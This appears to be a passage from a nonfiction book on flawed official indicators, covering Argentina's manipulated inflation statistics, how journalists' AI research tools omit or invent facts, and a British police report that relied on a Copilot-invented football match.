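In December 2012, almost six years after the takeover, Cavallo and colleagues added an experiment to an online opinion poll to test how Argentines interpreted the official figures. They analysed the answers of 3,138 adults. A control group of 750 received no information. The others, in six groups of about 400, read one sentence giving the annual inflation rate as approximately 10, 20 or 30 percent. Three groups read that the rate came from an official INDEC indicator, and the other three that it came from an unofficial indicator from consultants, analysts and research centres. Everyone then estimated inflation over the previous twelve months.

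| Rate in the sentence | Average estimate, official source | Average estimate, unofficial source |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 28.5 | 26.4 |
| 20 percent | 33.6 | 28.9 |
| 30 percent | 42.1 | 34.8 |

The control group's average answer was 28.3 percent. People who read that official inflation was 10 percent, the official consumer price index figure at the time, gave almost the same answer. They had presumably heard the figure before and already taken it into account.

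A higher official number led people in the experiment to a higher estimate, so they were not ignoring official figures. They treated an official 10 percent much like an unofficial 20, and an official 20 much like an unofficial 30, as if adding about ten points to whatever INDEC published, which was roughly the true gap. Cavallo and colleagues had predicted this with a model in which a person corrects a figure for the bias they believe it has, then averages it with other information, giving more weight to sources that seem more precise.

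This result has limitations. The sample was much better educated than the country (61 percent had a college degree, compared with 16 percent of adults), and only 24 percent had voted for President Cristina Kirchner in 2011, compared with 54 percent of voters. Weighting the answers to match the population gave similar results, but people who answer online political polls may follow the news more closely in ways that weights don't capture. Earlier experiments by the same economists suggest that only about half of such a reaction is real learning, and that the rest comes from people repeating a number they have just read or trying to please the researchers.

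The economist Stefan Nagel raised a different problem in a comment published with the paper. All the figures were real, but INDEC's "20 percent" was the GDP deflator, a broader price measure used to adjust national income for inflation, and its "30 percent" was wage growth. The sentence did not mention this. Nagel argued that the experiment worked only if people mistook these figures for consumer price inflation, and some may not have.

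Nagel also mentioned a case from Ecuador, where a software bug distorted the official inflation rate for several months. Paul Carrillo and Shahe Emran found that the error substantially affected what people expected. The comparison suggests that Argentines discounted INDEC's figures because they had reason to distrust them. Newspapers had reported the takeover, employees had protested, and rival estimates appeared on front pages.

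### What shoppers remembered

People also judge inflation by what they remember paying, and related experiments by Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia found that they rely heavily on their impressions of supermarket prices. In 2013 the government extended price controls to hundreds of products in the large chains, which gave the economists a chance to test how accurate those memories were. Interviewers stood outside four branches of a supermarket in Buenos Aires, scanned customers' receipts, and asked what the products cost now and what they had cost a year earlier. The economists could compare the answers with prices their software had copied from the supermarket's website.

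Prices of controlled products had risen by 1.9 percent on average and prices of other products by 21.7 percent, but shoppers remembered about the same increase for both. They knew fairly well what they had just paid but overestimated how much prices had gone up, so they must have remembered last year's prices as lower than they were.

People could tell from such memories that an official rate of 10 percent was much too low, but could not use them to estimate the actual rate well. They needed records to see that a large group of prices had almost stopped rising.

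Distrust also made it harder for people to believe that inflation was falling. The main unofficial index, which the private firm PriceStats calculates from online prices, fell from 25.8 percent in January 2013 to 17.7 percent in May. Households still expected inflation of nearly 30 percent. They may have thought that the controls wouldn't last, but people also responded less to low figures in the experiment, where raising the unofficial figure from 20 to 30 percent moved their estimates about twice as much as raising it from 10 to 20. Cavallo and colleagues suggest that years of false figures had taught people to suspect any low number, whoever published it, but they had no data from before 2007 to test this.

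### Prices that did not pass through the government

Automated collection gave people more access to actual prices in Argentina because the software took them directly from the shops, without going through officials. Cavallo could also run it from abroad, while economists inside the country were easier for the government to pressure. In March 2011 the government fined several consultants 500,000 pesos each for refusing to hand over their methods. A judge rejected the fines, but in September the government threatened to prosecute consultants who kept publishing, and most of them stopped. Seven provinces announced that they would stop publishing their own indices. Opposition members of Congress, who were immune from prosecution, kept the consultants' estimates public by publishing a monthly average.

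A chatbot like today's, searching the news in 2010, would almost certainly have found the dispute over INDEC, because newspapers covered it widely. But as in Puerto Rico, it could only have summarised what people had published, and the government was trying to silence those people. Software that copied price tags could have measured inflation even if every consultant had stopped publishing, and machine analysis of images and documents can sometimes give investigators similarly direct access to evidence.

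Cavallo's software also had a much simpler job than a chatbot. It copied each price from a known place on a web page, so anyone who opened the same page that day could check it. A language model could now help sort thousands of products into categories, which Cavallo describes as one of the most complex parts of the work. Letting it estimate missing prices would be much riskier, because nobody could check those estimates against a shop's website.

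Online price data were never complete. Cavallo and Bertolotto (2016), in *Serie completa de inflación de Argentina de 1943 a 2016*, point out that rents, medical procedures and education are hard to find on the web. The government could also influence the prices the software recorded. The 2013 price controls concentrated on the big chains that supplied most of PriceStats' data, which helps explain why its index fell so quickly. The fall was real for the products it tracked, but it probably overstated how much inflation had slowed elsewhere.

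### Why noticing was not enough

By the spring of 2008, a website was using online prices to publish daily inflation figures about three times as high as the official ones. People had documented the error, and others believed them. Of the five steps the maths teacher had to complete, only revision remained, and it took more than seven years.

The delay cost the government money too. It saved some money on bonds whose payments rose with official inflation, but its own pension funds held most of them. Investors demanded higher interest on new debt, and in 2008 the government paid 15 percent on debt it sold to Venezuela. The Economist stopped printing INDEC's inflation rate in February 2012 and replaced it with the PriceStats index. A year later the International Monetary Fund formally censured Argentina for the quality of its statistics. In January 2014 INDEC introduced a new index that at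 first agreed with the unofficial estimates, but they began to diverge again within months.

Cavallo suggests that the government originally wanted to hide what it thought was a temporary rise in prices, then found it harder every year to admit that it had been lying. This is speculation, but it is plausible because publishing an accurate figure would have roughly doubled the official inflation rate overnight.

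In the meantime, people who knew about the error could partly protect themselves. Workers could ask for raises in line with actual prices, and the government raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012. But INDEC also used the false index to calculate other indicators, which nobody could check while shopping. It counted people as poor if their income was too low for a basket of goods, so understating the cost of the basket reduced the number of people counted as poor. The official poverty rate in early 2011 was 9.9 percent. Cavallo adjusted the basket's cost for online prices and calculated a rate of 25.9 percent. In April 2014 the government stopped publishing the official poverty figure.

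INDEC kept publishing the price index until Mauricio Macri, an opposition politician, became president in December 2015. His new head of INDEC, Jorge Todesca, compared the office to "scorched earth" and suspended the index, leaving Argentina without an official national inflation rate. Bevacqua returned as technical director and estimated that a replacement index would take eight months, but the new government fired her in February 2016. To give researchers a continuous series, Cavallo and Bertolotto combined the official index through 2006, the province of San Luis's index for most of 2007, and the online index after that.

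### The outdated basket of 2026

INDEC's inflation rate became controversial again in February 2026, this time because of its weights. The index still used a basket from 2004, and INDEC had prepared a replacement based on 2017–18. INDEC's head, Marco Lavagna, resigned eight days before the first figure from the new index was due. The Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index* reported that the economy minister, Luis Caputo, had decided to delay the change until inflation was firmly under control, and that Caputo said Lavagna resigned because of this decision. Caputo argued that if inflation fell under the new index, people might credit the change in measurement instead of the economy.

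*Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity, economists say* (Debre, 2026) describes how the old basket gave weight to DVDs and landline phones but too little to services such as electricity and health care. Those services had become much more expensive as President Javier Milei cut subsidies. If services go up by 60 percent and everything else by 20 percent, inflation is 28 percent when services make up 20 percent of the basket and 34 percent when they make up 35 percent.

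Outsiders could recognise this problem using only INDEC's own price data and a more recent set of weights. Qualy estimated inflation since December 2023 at 344.3 percent with the postponed weights, 15.5 points above the official figure, according to El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*. Because prices had more than quadrupled by then, the new index would have been only about 3.6 percent higher than the old one after more than two and a half years. The newspaper El Destape found a larger effect using a basket updated to 2026. Núñez (2026), in *Inflación*, reported yearly inflation of 36.2 percent on that basket, compared with 33.4 percent officially. Even this gap is far smaller than the gap of ten points a year in the Kirchner period.

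Cavallo's supermarket software would probably have missed the problem. His index checked INDEC's prices independently but used INDEC's own weights, and supermarkets do not sell most of the services that caused the problem.

The government's decision revived old suspicions, and Argentine shares fell by several percent. INDEC then published a monthly rate of 2.9 percent for January, which reassured some analysts because it was higher than most private forecasters had calculated. Nearly two decades after the takeover, the political consultant Sergio Berensztein told Debre that a figure of 1.2 or 2 percent would not have been credible.

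Officials have since given other reasons for keeping the old basket. In September the government's spokesman acknowledged that the index needed updating but ruled out doing so because an election year was approaching, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*. In November the cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, told the Senate that the index was "robust" and gave no date for a change. He told a senator who had asked to see INDEC's internal documents that its technical reports and memos were not public, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026).

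## Journalists who research stories with AI tools

Omaya Sosa Pascual found Puerto Rico's uncounted deaths by asking mayors, police officers and hospital staff. A reporter covering the same story today might start by asking a chatbot for the background. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) describes a journalist at a commercial news organisation in China who works this way. She used to type queries into Google one at a time and piece together the scattered results. Now she has ChatGPT and Claude collect material first, to get a rough idea of the story and of angles other reporters may have missed. She doesn't use everything they return, because they often make mistakes.

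She was one of 16 media professionals whom Yu and colleagues interviewed, ten in Germany, four in China and two in Malaysia. The researchers also tested how AI systems handle the kind of work these people described. They were studying the diversity of news, meaning the range of sources and perspectives that reach the public. Their findings also bear on whether journalists will notice a misleading indicator, because a reporter can't check an official number against a source she has never heard of.

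### Research, transcription and editing

The best survey of how many journalists use AI is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which covered a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 56 percent used AI for work at least once a week, mostly to process language. At least once a month, 49 percent used it for transcription or captions, 33 percent for translation and 30 percent for checking grammar or copy-editing. Fewer used it that often to research stories (22 percent) or to check facts or assess sources (12 percent).

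Transcription software processes an interview the reporter has already done, and she can replay the recording if a sentence looks odd. A research tool influences whom she interviews, so the 22 percent matter more here than the 49 percent.

Other surveys have weaker samples, and they disagree about how many journalists use AI. Cision, a company that sells software to public relations firms, surveyed nearly 1,900 journalists in 19 markets for its 2026 report. *Journalists using AI to save time but don’t want AI-generated pitches* (Abramo, 2026) reports that 21 percent did not use AI, down from 33 percent a year earlier. Using AI for research and fact-checking (43 percent) had become about as common as using it to transcribe or summarise interviews (41 percent). Medianet's *Journalists embrace AI despite rising concerns and threat to jobs, report reveals* reports that 54 percent of 803 journalists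 in Australia used AI, up from 37 percent in 2024. In late 2024, the Thomson Reuters Foundation found that more than 80 percent of about 200 journalists in more than 70 countries used AI, but all of them had attended its training programmes.

The difference between the British 22 percent and Cision's 43 percent doesn't show that journalists' use of AI for research has doubled, because Cision combined research with fact-checking and surveyed different countries. Cision and Medianet both found that overall use had risen since their own earlier surveys, which is better evidence of a trend.

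Reporters who investigate governments use AI for research too. The Collier Prize's *State of Accountability Journalism* (2026), a University of Florida survey of 80 American journalists, lists research, data analysis and organising notes as their top uses of AI. The sample is small, but these are the journalists most likely to challenge an official figure.

Editors may not know which stories began with a chatbot. Story research was the fourth most common task for which British journalists used AI themselves, but the eighth most common for which they had seen it used at their main outlet. The Reuters Institute suggests that some don't feel comfortable telling colleagues about their AI use. An editor at a German public broadcaster told Yu and colleagues that she sometimes used her own AI assistant at work because the approved one didn't do everything she needed.

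### The source horizon

Yu and colleagues use the term "source horizon" for the range of sources that AI-assisted research makes available to a journalist. They divide it into four layers, and a source can drop out at any of them.

1. Some sources exist but are not online, such as local knowledge and people whom nobody has interviewed. Leovigildo Cotté's death for lack of oxygen was in this layer until Sosa Pascual wrote about it.
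2. A system can retrieve only some of what is online. The reporter in China asked for Arabic sources on a foundation in the Middle East and got none. Her tools also couldn't read WeChat Official Accounts, where many Chinese companies and new media outlets publish material that appears nowhere else.
3. The system presents only part of what it can retrieve, and the wording of the question affects which part. One German journalist phrased a question in different ways and got opposing answers, supported by articles from the same outlet.
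4. The journalist uses only some of what the system presents. A reporter at a state-affiliated organisation in China gave priority to government websites, major news organisations and academic journals.

The last of these habits is sensible for most stories, but it is close to useless for checking a government's own figures, because the reporter would be comparing them with information from the same government.

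Journalists can look beyond an AI tool's first answer by giving it documents, rephrasing the question or going out to report, but they need some reason to think that the answer was too narrow.

### A groundwater permit in Germany

On 31 October 2026, Yu and colleagues gave research tasks to GPT-6, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3, using the same interfaces as ordinary customers. One task drew on an investigation by CORRECTIV, a German non-profit newsroom, into industrial groundwater use, which anyone could read online. The researchers asked what year the Böklunder plant's groundwater permit was valid until and how much water the plant could extract each year.

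GPT-6 and Claude did not find the figures, and their answers made this clear. Gemini answered 2040 and 450,000 cubic metres, but the correct figures were 2042 and 1.3 million cubic metres. A reporter who trusted Gemini would have thought the plant could take about a third as much water as its permit allowed. When the researchers supplied the article's address, all three systems answered correctly.

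The systems could therefore read and understand the article, and the failure came earlier, in finding it or choosing to use it. A reporter who already knows about the investigation can easily fix this by supplying the article's address, but one who relies on the tool to learn what others have uncovered doesn't have the address.

The reporter could at least see the gap in the answers from GPT-6 and Claude, probably because she had asked for two specific figures. If she had asked more generally about food companies and groundwater, an answer built from company reports and government pages could have been entirely accurate and seemed complete, with no sign that CORRECTIV had investigated the subject.

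Another task resembled the problem of counting Puerto Rico's deaths. A study in China CDC Weekly, a public health journal, estimated that the heat waves of June 2023 in northern China caused 1,036 excess deaths. A supplementary table gave a second estimate of 1,308, about a quarter higher, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 754 to 1,945. It came from a sensitivity analysis, which repeats a calculation under different assumptions to see how much the answer changes. Yu and colleagues asked for this second estimate. All three systems found the study and described its main findings, but none gave the figure. Gemini identified the right table but left out its numbers. When given the address, GPT-6 answered correctly, Claude could not open the file, and Gemini gave a partial answer that still lacked the estimate.

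A reporter checking how certain the death toll was would have needed that table. Instead, she would have had a correct number from a real study, with a citation.

The remaining tasks used a Brisbane City Council post on Facebook about rubbish collection and a WeChat article about a cooperation agreement. The researchers supplied both URLs, and five of the six answers acknowledged that the system could not open the page. The sixth, from Gemini, described a suspended collection without citing a source or showing that it had read the post. Claude's answers to both tasks included possibly related material, with a warning that the connection was unconfirmed. This is much safer because the reporter knows what she still has to check.

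Yu and colleagues chose these four cases to illustrate how information can disappear, so the cases can't show how often it does. They also didn't run the same questions through an ordinary search engine. A reporter using Google might have missed the CORRECTIV investigation too.

### Why journalists treat a gap as a faulty tool

A search engine still lists the sources it ranks low, and a persistent reporter may find one on the third page. A chatbot's answer combines only the sources the system selected, so checking it sentence by sentence won't reveal the ones it left out.

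The reporter in China did notice one gap. When she researched a topic she had written about before, "the AI's feedback consisted entirely of my own previous coverage". She recognised the articles because she had written them, but a colleague new to the subject might have taken them for a reasonable sample of what was known. If the reporter had used them to check her new story, she would have been checking it against her own earlier work. Another participant found that a seemingly useful source was an obscure outlet reposting someone else's material, which makes one source look like two.

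Nine of the 16 participants described similar limitations in their own work, including invented facts, incomplete searches and summaries that lacked important context. Almost all of them saw these as problems of accuracy or skill. They went back to the original documents, gave the model more context, rewrote the prompt or did the job themselves. One editor requested a draft reply to a reader's complaint, got one bogged down in irrelevant technical detail, and concluded, "That's obviously a prompt error."

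The same people talked quite differently about AI that tailors news for readers, worrying about echo chambers and citizens losing a shared set of facts. Yu and colleagues explain the difference by how journalists understand their profession. Journalists regard research tools as part of their own craft and judge them by how well they work, but they judge what reaches the public by journalism's duty to the public. Visibility also matters. Photo editors do discuss AI images in terms of stereotypes and bias, because everyone can see the stereotype in the picture.

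A reporter who decides that her prompt was bad will fix the prompt and not tell anyone about the gap she found. Nobody else in the newsroom learns that the tool can't find Arabic sources, so nobody asks how many stories that has affected. In *FAccT-Checked*, Sorrentino, Barbini and Gatica-Perez (2026) reviewed 209 publications and other records and concluded that editorial judgement moves to language models without anyone explicitly deciding that it should. The interviews fit that description fairly well.

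Professional standards don't help journalists much in noticing when an indicator is wrong. A reporter with limited pay and time told Yu and colleagues that she could do only so much verification, but could show that "every sentence in my article has a source." An article about Puerto Rico's hurricane that cited the government's death toll of 16 would have met that standard, although the actual toll was far higher.

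Sixteen interviews can't establish how common any of this is among journalists. Yu and colleagues chose people from a range of jobs and organisations to get varied accounts, and recruited partly through their own professional contacts. They used an AI model, Claude, to merge their initial interview codes into a set of 141, then reviewed the set and changed eight of the 72 decisions flagged for attention.

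### What drops out when AI rewrites a story

Information can also disappear after the reporting is finished. Yu and colleagues had four language models rewrite each of 12 published articles from Germany, Australia and China for five audiences, such as young people who get their news from social media and specialists in the subject. With two versions of the instructions, this produced 480 texts. A researcher and a journalist had picked out 31 pieces of information that a reader would need to understand the articles, two to four in each, including central claims, important figures and qualifications.

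None of the texts left out enough to change its main idea, but they kept only about 75 percent of the essential information, from 70.8 percent for the weakest model to 80.3 percent for the best. The models lost roughly two essential facts in every three texts. Telling them to change only the form, and not the facts, attributions or degree of certainty, raised the share kept by 2.8 to 8.9 percentage points.

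One article described a German plan to convert vacant buildings into affordable housing. The version for young readers explained the policy's aims but left out that safety requirements would stay in force, which the version for German learners included. An editor who checked each version for errors would have passed both.

Some loss was inevitable because the German and English texts had to fit into 120 to 180 words. The researchers did not ask human editors to shorten the same articles, so the test can't show that people would do better. They also used software to judge whether a fact had survived. They made it more lenient because it failed to detect facts that people could see, and its results then matched human judgments in 91 percent of 103 checks. Part of the missing quarter may therefore be measurement error.

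Losing even a few qualifications is a problem when a story reports an indicator. News reports often use a single sentence to warn that a death count covers only certified cases, or that a price index uses old weights. Readers of a version that omits this sentence have no reason to doubt the number.

### How assistants answer questions about the news

In June and July 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC to test AI assistants. ASIS's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages for accuracy, sourcing, context and separation of opinion from fact. Of more than 3,000 answers, 45 percent had at least one significant problem, which the EBU and BBC defined as one that could materially mislead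 the user.

Sourcing was the most common weakness. MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says* reports that 31 percent of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or incorrect attributions. Twenty percent had invented details or outdated information, and some of these answers also had sourcing problems. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers. A wrong attribution harms a reporter more than a casual reader, because the reporter needs the original source to check anything else in the answer.

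The broadcasters had a stake in the result, and the EBU and BBC used their report to demand more control over how AI companies use publishers' work. Assistants have also changed so much since the summer of 2025 that 45 percent is a poor guide to how often they go wrong today. This was the second round of the research, after one that the BBC published in February 2025, and the EBU (2025) said it was looking for a way to continue on a rolling basis. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the same figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

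Chatbots did better in a more recent test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The two organizations wrote 30 questions based on falsehoods spread by Russia, China and Iran and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the Kyiv-Pechersk Lavra, a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, reports that the chatbots were more likely than the search engines to challenge such claims. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the AI summaries above search results did less well.

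All 30 questions contained or implied something false, so they tested whether a system would recognise a false claim, but not whether it would mention a true fact that the user hadn't thought to ask about. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes three other recent audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement. These tests used different questions and criteria, so it would be rash to infer a trend from them, but they suggest that AI systems can become more truthful without becoming more complete.

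### The mistakes that come to light

The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of cases in which AI has embarrassed a newsroom. The list, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), had more than 30 cases by October 2026, and it often records how someone noticed the problem.

Some mistakes were fairly obvious. The Telegraph published a paragraph in which a chatbot apparently offered two more subheadings for the article. Other mistakes were noticed by people who knew the facts first-hand. The Dutch novelist Thomas Heerma van Voss read a magazine's account of his own book and found the plot wrong. He asked ChatGPT what the book was about and got a similar answer. An editor at the Mississippi Free Press became suspicious of a columnist, who turned out not to exist, only when an invoice arrived under a different name.

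Invented quotations are easy to check once somebody decides to ask the person quoted. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) recounts how the freelance journalist Menno van den Bos checked the blog of Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive who had been summarising reports with AI tools. Van den Bos contacted the people who appeared in it, including staff at Columbia University, and found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of 53 posts. Even so, the New York Times took more than two weeks to correct a false quotation it had attributed to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition. An AI tool had summarised his views and presented the summary as his words.

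When the technology website CNET learned that one of its AI-assisted articles contained errors, its editors reviewed all 77 such articles and corrected 41. Many of the errors were small, but outsiders had evidently noticed only a fraction of them.

The list also includes a case in which newsrooms mistook one another's decisions to publish for independent checks. Canadian outlets published more than two dozen pieces by Daniel Robson, apparently an AI-generated persona. The editor of the magazine Policy Options accepted one partly because Robson's name had already appeared elsewhere, and later called this "a form of trust cascade". The scheme was exposed after Robson pitched a story to Türkiye Today and refused a video call. The Ottawa Citizen now requires new opinion writers to meet a staff journalist in person.

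None of the entries concerns a story that lacked an important fact because an AI tool failed to return it. Given how many journalists now use AI for research, such stories probably exist but probably don't produce complaints. Poilievre could object to words he had never said, and a reader can look for a book that doesn't exist. But to object to an omission, someone has to know the missing fact and realise that the reporter didn't. The mayor of Yauco knew of 12 deaths that were not on Puerto Rico's official list, and told a reporter about them because she came and asked.

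### The experts reporters always call

The German editor with her own AI assistant told Yu and colleagues that journalists had narrow perspectives long before they had chatbots. Reporters fall into routines and keep consulting the same experts, she said, and AI can help them find others. A reporter in China also thought AI disrupted his habits of thinking. A third participant tells models to go beyond the structure he has proposed, because they otherwise tend to agree with him.

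This is a good reply, and nothing in the study refutes it. Yu and colleagues did not compare a reporter using a chatbot with the same reporter using a contact book and a search engine, which would be the proper comparison. They acknowledge that AI may introduce perspectives that journalists would otherwise overlook. A foreign correspondent might have found an economist who measured prices in Buenos Aires in 2008 more easily with a chatbot than by calling three numbers at the ministry.

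Newsrooms have also built tools that can process more material than a reporter could. The Cronkite School's *A Field Report* catalogues 160 AI projects that 101 news organisations launched between late 2022 and the end of 2025. Most automate routine production, such as summaries and transcripts, but some monitor public meetings or search large collections of documents. Reporters have used machine analysis to uncover things that official accounts missed. When no reporter attends a council meeting, having a transcript still improves coverage.

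But these benefits apply to what is already on record, and fewer people are adding to that record. Steven Waldman, the president of the campaign group Rebuild Local News, told Congress in 2026 that the United States had 40 reporters per 100,000 people in 2002 and has 8.2 today, according to the Collier Prize survey. At those rates, a county of 50,000 people would have gone from 20 reporters to about four. Chatbots arrived two decades into that period, so they can't have caused most of the decline, but Waldman warned that AI now threatens local outlets by reducing their visibility and traffic.

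In Yu and colleagues' terms, the loss is in the first layer, where a better search tool can't make up for it. The sources that remain plentiful are the ones institutions write about themselves. In the Medianet survey, 86 percent of Australian journalists used press releases, which had overtaken industry contacts as their top source of stories. Medianet's business is distributing press releases, so it has an interest in that result, but the result fits with what American reporters told the Collier Prize researchers. Two-thirds named access to people and records as their greatest challenge, and about a third had been shut out of a briefing or press event by a government or political leader at least once.

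AI could still help indirectly by taking over desk work so that the remaining reporters can go out more. Local newsrooms are trying versions of this. The Pew Research Center notes that Cleveland's Plain Dealer uses AI to draft articles. Its reporters will be able to check more facts firsthand if they spend the hours they used to spend writing in courtrooms and clinics, but not if the paper employs fewer of them.

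So far there is little sign that AI has given journalists more time for complex work. The Reuters Institute found that British journalists who used AI often were no happier than others with the time they had for work such as in-depth interviews and investigations. Those who never used AI were the most satisfied. The survey was done only once, so it can't rule out that journalists turned to AI because they were short of time and would have had even less without it.

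## British police and the football match that never took place

Someone misquoted in a newspaper can complain, but an official briefing may have only a dozen readers, who seldom have the time or knowledge to check it. In October 2025 West Midlands Police, the force responsible for Birmingham, gave a local committee a written report on the supporters of Maccabi Tel Aviv, an Israeli football club. According to the report, Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United, but the two clubs have never played each other. A member of the force had got the claim from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

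The report was meant to justify the police's assessment of how much trouble Maccabi's supporters would cause at a match against Aston Villa. That assessment was an indicator, because the committee relied on it in deciding whether to let the supporters in. It was wrong in several ways, and the invented match was probably one of the least important errors.

### Before and after the ban

Villa were due to host Maccabi on 6 November 2025. Birmingham's safety advisory group, a forum where the police, the council and other bodies advise on safety at sports grounds, met several times beforehand. On 16 October it heard the police's preferred option, and its chair advised Villa that day to give Maccabi's supporters no tickets. The written report that mentioned the West Ham match came on 24 October, when the group met again after heavy public criticism.

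The dates come from *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the home secretary, sent on 14 January 2026. Later accounts often blur them. The police watchdog, the IOPC (2026), says the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision" to ban the fans, but that decision was made on 16 October, so the briefing can't have caused it. At most it helped to keep the ban in place at the second meeting, where the chair had promised to consider the question afresh.

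But the police had believed for weeks before the ban that the match had taken place. Guildford (2026), then the chief constable, told MPs in a letter that the force's intelligence manager ran the Copilot search on 5 September and that day emailed the results to the silver commander, the officer in charge of tactics. The silver commander's plan included the match. On 17 September the intelligence manager mentioned the match again at the first meeting of the gold group, which set the strategy.

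The passage about the match probably didn't sway anyone. Lord Mann, the government's adviser on antisemitism, read it out to MPs. It described the match only as Maccabi's most recent appearance in Britain and didn't mention any trouble. On 22 September, five days after the gold meeting, officers were still planning for away supporters to attend, according to Moore's article for the radio station LBC, *Home Secretary 'no confidence' in police chief after 'damming' report*. They changed their minds because of their understanding of events in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax.

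AI may have done more damage through the force's claims about Amsterdam. Cooke's letter attributes only the West Ham error to AI, but the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), published in February, reports that the MPs had seen confidential evidence that some of the key Amsterdam claims also came from a Copilot query. On 9 October the chair of the safety group had asked the police for a clearer rationale. The gold commander's reply the next day, six days before the ban, included material from an AI search.

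Cooke found that officers did not repeat the letter's errors aloud on 16 October, but he thought the errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose what to recommend. The MPs do not identify which statements came from Copilot, so it is hard to judge how much AI contributed to the ban. Copilot's less conspicuous contributions to the account of Amsterdam were more likely to affect the decision than the invented match that became famous.

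### Eight errors

Cooke lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October. All but the first concern Amsterdam.

| Police report | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch commanders gave the figure as 1,200 |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
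| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Some fans targeted individuals, but there was no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| They tore down Palestinian flags | Dutch police knew of one; official reports record three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | One official report mentions an assault on one driver |
| They threw members of the public into the river | Somebody, apparently from a pro-Palestinian group, threw a Maccabi fan into a canal |
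| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

The seven errors about Amsterdam all made the disorder look worse or the fans more dangerous. If careless mistakes were equally likely to exaggerate or understate, the chance that all seven would exaggerate would be 1 in 128 (0.5 to the seventh power). This is a rough guide, because Cooke listed only some of the errors he found. Still, it fits his diagnosis of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and believe whatever supports a view one already holds. He found no evidence that antisemitism influenced the recommendation.

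Some of the errors have an ordinary human explanation. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that the 5,000 officers they had mentioned to the British police were those deployed in Paris for a match of the Israeli national team. Guildford later called the figure a "professional assumption". The figure of 500 to 600 fans may also have come from a mix-up. Mann, who had read the Dutch reports, told MPs that someone had added together two separate groups: a crowd of 50 to 70 around the incidents with the flag and the taxis, and about 400 Israelis in a casino, whom the Dutch police had been called to protect from an ambush. If he is right, the report described several hundred people who were in danger as attackers.

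A chatbot summarising several documents could make the same mistake as a tired officer, and the sentence would look the same, so nobody reading the report could tell which of its errors came from a machine.

The force had access to the ground truth. Its officers had held a video meeting with Dutch commanders on 1 October and had reviewed the official Dutch reports, which contained the correct version of the canal incident and of the officer's injury. They then weakened that access by not recording the meeting. The officer who attended took notes by hand, turned them into an email on 9 October and threw the notes away, so inspectors could not establish what the Dutch had said.

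Some of the material in the report had also bypassed the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence on the operation took no part in writing the report. Cooke concludes that the force failed to validate what it relied on. The unit might well have corrected the claims about Amsterdam. It is less clear that the unit would have caught the nonexistent West Ham match, which the force's own intelligence manager had supplied.

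In early September the police had also received intelligence, which they graded as high-confidence, that some people in Birmingham were calling on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Yet the evidence they gave the safety group focused on the danger from Maccabi's fans, and their press release of 16 October did not mention the danger to those fans. This omission was far more misleading than the invented match. It came out because the UK Football Policing Unit, a national body, reviewed the force's records, and MPs obtained the review and published it.

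### Who noticed

The JC, a Jewish newspaper in London, describes itself as the first outlet to question the force's account of Amsterdam. The Sunday Times then obtained the written report and asked the Dutch police about it. The Dutch police didn't recognise parts of it, and the newspaper published their response on 23 November. Cooke points out that this was to be expected, because only some of the report came from the meeting with the Dutch. But the reporters had asked a good question, and they had asked people who had been on duty in Amsterdam.

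They could ask it only because somebody leaked the report. Cooke considers the handling of the report a serious failure, since it contained sensitive intelligence that the police should have removed before sharing it. But the leak let outsiders compare the report with the facts. If the report had stayed inside the safety group, a correction would have depended on members who had already accepted the police's recommendation.

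On 1 December Mann told MPs that the West Ham match had not happened. According to the UK Parliament transcript, he knew that West Ham had beaten the Greek club Olympiacos 1–0 on the supposed date of the match. He had been at Maccabi's real last match in Britain, against Chelsea, and had travelled to Amsterdam to meet the mayor and the chief of police. Few readers of a police report would have that background, although anyone suspicious enough to look up West Ham's results would have found the error in a minute.

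Mann also said that if Maccabi's supporters had come to London two years earlier, the Metropolitan Police would have a report on how they behaved, and officers in Birmingham would have had every reason to request it for their own purposes. By his count Maccabi had played 103 away matches in Europe, and most of them would have produced a police report somewhere. Cooke found that the force spoke only to the Dutch. The invented match stayed in police planning for seven weeks partly because nobody used it for anything, such as phoning London for advice, which would have exposed it.

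The police had an earlier warning too. JOE reports that Guildford told MPs an officer had first searched the system that football officers across the country use for reports on previous games, found nothing relevant, and then turned to Google. The empty result was accurate, since there had been no recent match in Britain to report on, but the police took it for a gap in their records that they needed to fill.

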